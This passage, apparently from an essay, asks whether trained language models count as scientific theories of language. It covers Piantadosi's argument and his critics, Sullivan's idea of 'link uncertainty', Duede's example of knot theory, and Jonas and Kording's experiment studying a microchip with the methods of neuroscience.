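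But he also notes that Congress could add a tenth judge. The formula would then give 45 handshakes, while the table would have no entry. If a theory is supposed to cover unseen cases, the formula and the table are different theories that happen to agree so far. A trained network is more than a table because it gives answers for new inputs, but without an account of how it works, we can't easily tell where those answers stop being reliable.

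Norvig borrows a distinction from the statistician Leo Breiman. Some researchers assume that a fairly simple process produced their data and try to identify it. Others look for any function that predicts well, however complicated, and don't expect its form to match the true process. Norvig argues that complex subjects such as language need the second approach. Its predictions can be excellent, but by Breiman's description they aren't evidence that the function works the way nature does.

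### Are language models theories of language?

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, a paper that first circulated in 2023, goes further than Norvig and treats the trained models themselves as theories. He asks us to imagine a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance, r, or with its square. The physicist could fit the number α in this formula to measurements of the force, F:

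F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

If the best value of α is close to 0, the data support the second theory, so fitting α is a way of comparing theories. Piantadosi thinks that training a network does the same thing over a vast space of theories that nobody has written down.

To show why the winning theory might be hard to recognise, he rewrites the formula in an obscure form:

F = (α(r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

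The denominator is just r², so a line of algebra turns this baffling-looking expression back into the original. He says that with billions of parameters, it could be hard to work out what is going on "even though the theory is certainly in there".

In their favour, language models are precise enough to run, and they make predictions that anyone can test. When Piantadosi was writing, the best model on SyntaxGym, a collection of tests of grammatical constructions, scored nearly 90%. He says supporters of at least one leading generative theory had apparently never entered SyntaxGym. He also argues that the models disprove several claims about what a learner needs, because they handle nested clauses and questions without built-in rules for either.

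In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) reply that prediction isn't explanation. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy initially fitted the observations better than Copernicus's, and no one regards networks that predict the motion of three bodies under gravity as an alternative to Newton's physics. They also object that Piantadosi's physicist already had both hypotheses and used the fit only to choose between them. They call the idea that a theory could be hidden in such a network a "category error".

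That claim is too strong, because Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law from a trained network, although they had built in much of the surrounding mechanics. But Piantadosi's "certainly" is also too strong, because Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits extremely well without having learned to calculate force. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a network contains a theory we would recognise.

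The comparisons with astronomy also assume that a better short theory exists. We can dismiss Ptolemy because Newton's law is shorter and explains more. Whether language has such a theory is part of the dispute, and Piantadosi replies to his critics that some phenomena may never have a description simple enough for us to understand. For instance, nobody can trace all the causes of a share's price.

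### Does a theory have to be statable apart from the model?

A theory can make predictions, and be rejected in favor of a better one, without having a readable statement. Someone who knows nothing about a model's parameters can still run it on new sentences and compare the results with what speakers say.

A short statement of a theory is much harder to do without when we compare theories. Suppose two training runs produce models with different weights but equally good grammar. We can't determine whether they embody the same theory by comparing the weights, so we would have to describe what both models do in some other terms. The same problem arises when a model makes a mistake, because researchers can retrain it but can't say which of its assumptions was false.

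Piantadosi compares language models to simulations of stock markets, where a few simple rules for individual traders can lead to booms and crashes that nobody could foresee. In those simulations, though, the rules are readable and only the outcome is complicated. With a language model, the readable rules are those of training. They are a theory of how something might learn a language, but they don't describe the language it has learned.

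Several of Piantadosi's best arguments are about learning in this sense. "A system can learn nested clauses from text without built-in rules for them" is a short, readable claim, and a trained model is strong evidence for it. People don't need to understand the model's parameters to accept that evidence. So they can agree with Piantadosi about what language models show without accepting that each model is a theory.

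It is a separate question whether human children learn in the same way. According to Kodner and colleagues, children hear at most about 10 million words a year, so GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens correspond to roughly 30,000 years of childhood. Children also often make irregular verbs regular, saying "feeled" instead of "felt", but almost never make regular verbs irregular, as in "wang" for "winged". Kodner and colleagues say that neural networks had failed for decades to reproduce this difference.

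Roni Katzir, another critic, points to patterns that hold across languages. For example, no known language has a rule requiring a word's sounds to form a palindrome. A model trained on English may predict English sentences without explaining why other languages lack such rules. Piantadosi thinks general limits on memory might explain their absence, since both children and monkeys can learn mirrored sequences, though monkeys find them much harder. That explanation would also be a short claim that researchers can state and test separately from any language model.

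In response to the complaint about data, Piantadosi cites evidence that a model can learn most features of grammar from 10 to 100 million words. The rest of the training seems to teach other things, such as facts about the world. He also cites his own earlier estimate that a speaker's knowledge of grammar takes few bits compared with knowledge of meaning. If this is right, a language model's knowledge of grammar, which is the part linguists argue about, might have a far shorter account than the whole model.

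In 2025, linguists still disagreed about what language models can reveal about language. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, reject both the view that the models reveal nothing about language and the view that they make linguistic theory useless. *Large language models are not about natural language* (December 2025), a reply, rejects all their arguments on the grounds that human language works in a fundamentally different way. It also objects to the word "model", which it argues should mean a theory of the underlying mechanism.

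Chesi (2025) thinks that the success of certain language models supports several key ideas of generative linguistics, because that success depends on specific assumptions about the models' architecture. He adds that the two sides' methods and jargon differ so much that their discussions are often circular. In *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, Hao (2025) argues that the crisis in generative linguistics comes from its limited social ambitions and has little to do with a lack of rigour. If Hao is right, better arguments about what counts as a theory may not settle the dispute.

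### Can an opaque model still help people understand something?

A model might help us understand the world without being a theory. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that weak evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's complexity, is the main limit on our understanding. She calls this "link uncertainty".

One of her cases is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as harmless or cancerous. Doctors have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to what they already understand. She contrasts it with a network that supposedly inferred people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers suggested a biological explanation, but the network might have relied on hairstyles, make-up or the angle of the camera. Both networks are opaque, but we learn much less from the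 second because the link between facial features and sexual orientation is so uncertain.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this works only for a weak kind of understanding. To explain why one lesion is cancerous and another isn't, we need to know which differences the network responds to. Goodfire's blood test supports both sides. Whether fragment length really reflects the disease is a question about the link, but nobody could have asked it before Goodfire looked inside the model.

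Eamon Duede avoids the problem by separating how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it. An opaque network can suggest an idea as long as scientists have some other way to check it. In one of his examples, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. The predictions were good enough to suggest an unknown connection between the two, and the researchers measured which geometric properties most influenced the predictions. This led the mathematicians to a conjecture, which they corrected and then proved. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the proof.

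Duede's argument is convincing for mathematics, where a proof can replace the network completely. It is less helpful when the network's prediction is the result, as with a forecast that nobody can check before acting on it. Even for knots, the mathematicians recovered one usable idea, not everything the network had learned.

### What would neuroscientists make of a computer chip?

Researchers can also study a model as they would a brain, by recording its activity and damaging its parts. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested such methods on a chip that people already understood completely, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip was used in early home computers and games consoles, and has about 3,500 transistors, which are tiny electronic switches.

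They simulated the chip while it ran three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The games stood in for an animal's behaviour. The simulation let them record the state of every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a brain.

They first disabled one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Disabling some transistors made no difference, and disabling others stopped every game. A few transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, when disabled. The transistors perform simple operations such as adding two bits, and a game fails if it needs an operation that no longer works, so this result does not show that the chip contains a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

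Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the dot being drawn on the screen, but these had no special role in producing the picture. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns, some matched real signals, such as the clock that keeps the chip in step. None of the methods revealed that the chip processes information by fetching instructions from memory one after another and carrying them out.

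This is a warning for anyone who interprets networks, because many of the methods are similar and can give results that are accurate and repeatable but misleading.

However, the chip does have a short account, a slim manual that describes what each of its 56 basic instructions does. The methods failed to recover this account even with perfect data, so when similar methods fail on a language model, their failure is only weak evidence that no short account exists.

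The experiment was hard partly because a whole game is a poor choice of behaviour to study. If the researchers had tested one instruction at a time, disabling transistors would probably have shown which were needed for addition. But they would first have had to suspect that there were instructions. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues could test their account of modular addition only after they had thought of waves.

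### Theory, instrument or natural object

The different positions ask people to state different things:

| The model as | What people have to be able to state | How they check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theory | How the model was built and trained | Compare its predictions with those of rivals | When it is wrong, nobody can say which assumption to change |
| An instrument | The result it helped to find | Prove or test the result without the model | Some results have no independent check |
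| A natural object | How one part works | Change that part and see whether the model behaves as expected | The description may be misleading, as with the Donkey Kong transistor |

The same network can play more than one of these roles. A mathematician can use it to find a conjecture while someone else studies how it represents knots. Only the first position depends on the claim that a model can be a theory before anyone has read it.

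Someone who treats a model as a natural object can accept having no short account of the whole, as anatomists do with the body. But there is less reason to spend years studying a model that will soon be out of date. Kodner and colleagues make this complaint about trying to explain the human mind by studying "an ever-cycling menagerie of opaque human artifacts". A detailed description of one model's quirks would probably go out of date with the model. A description of a mechanism that keeps reappearing, such as the arrangement of numbers around circles, could remain useful for later models, just as anatomists can describe the heart once and expect to find it in the next body.
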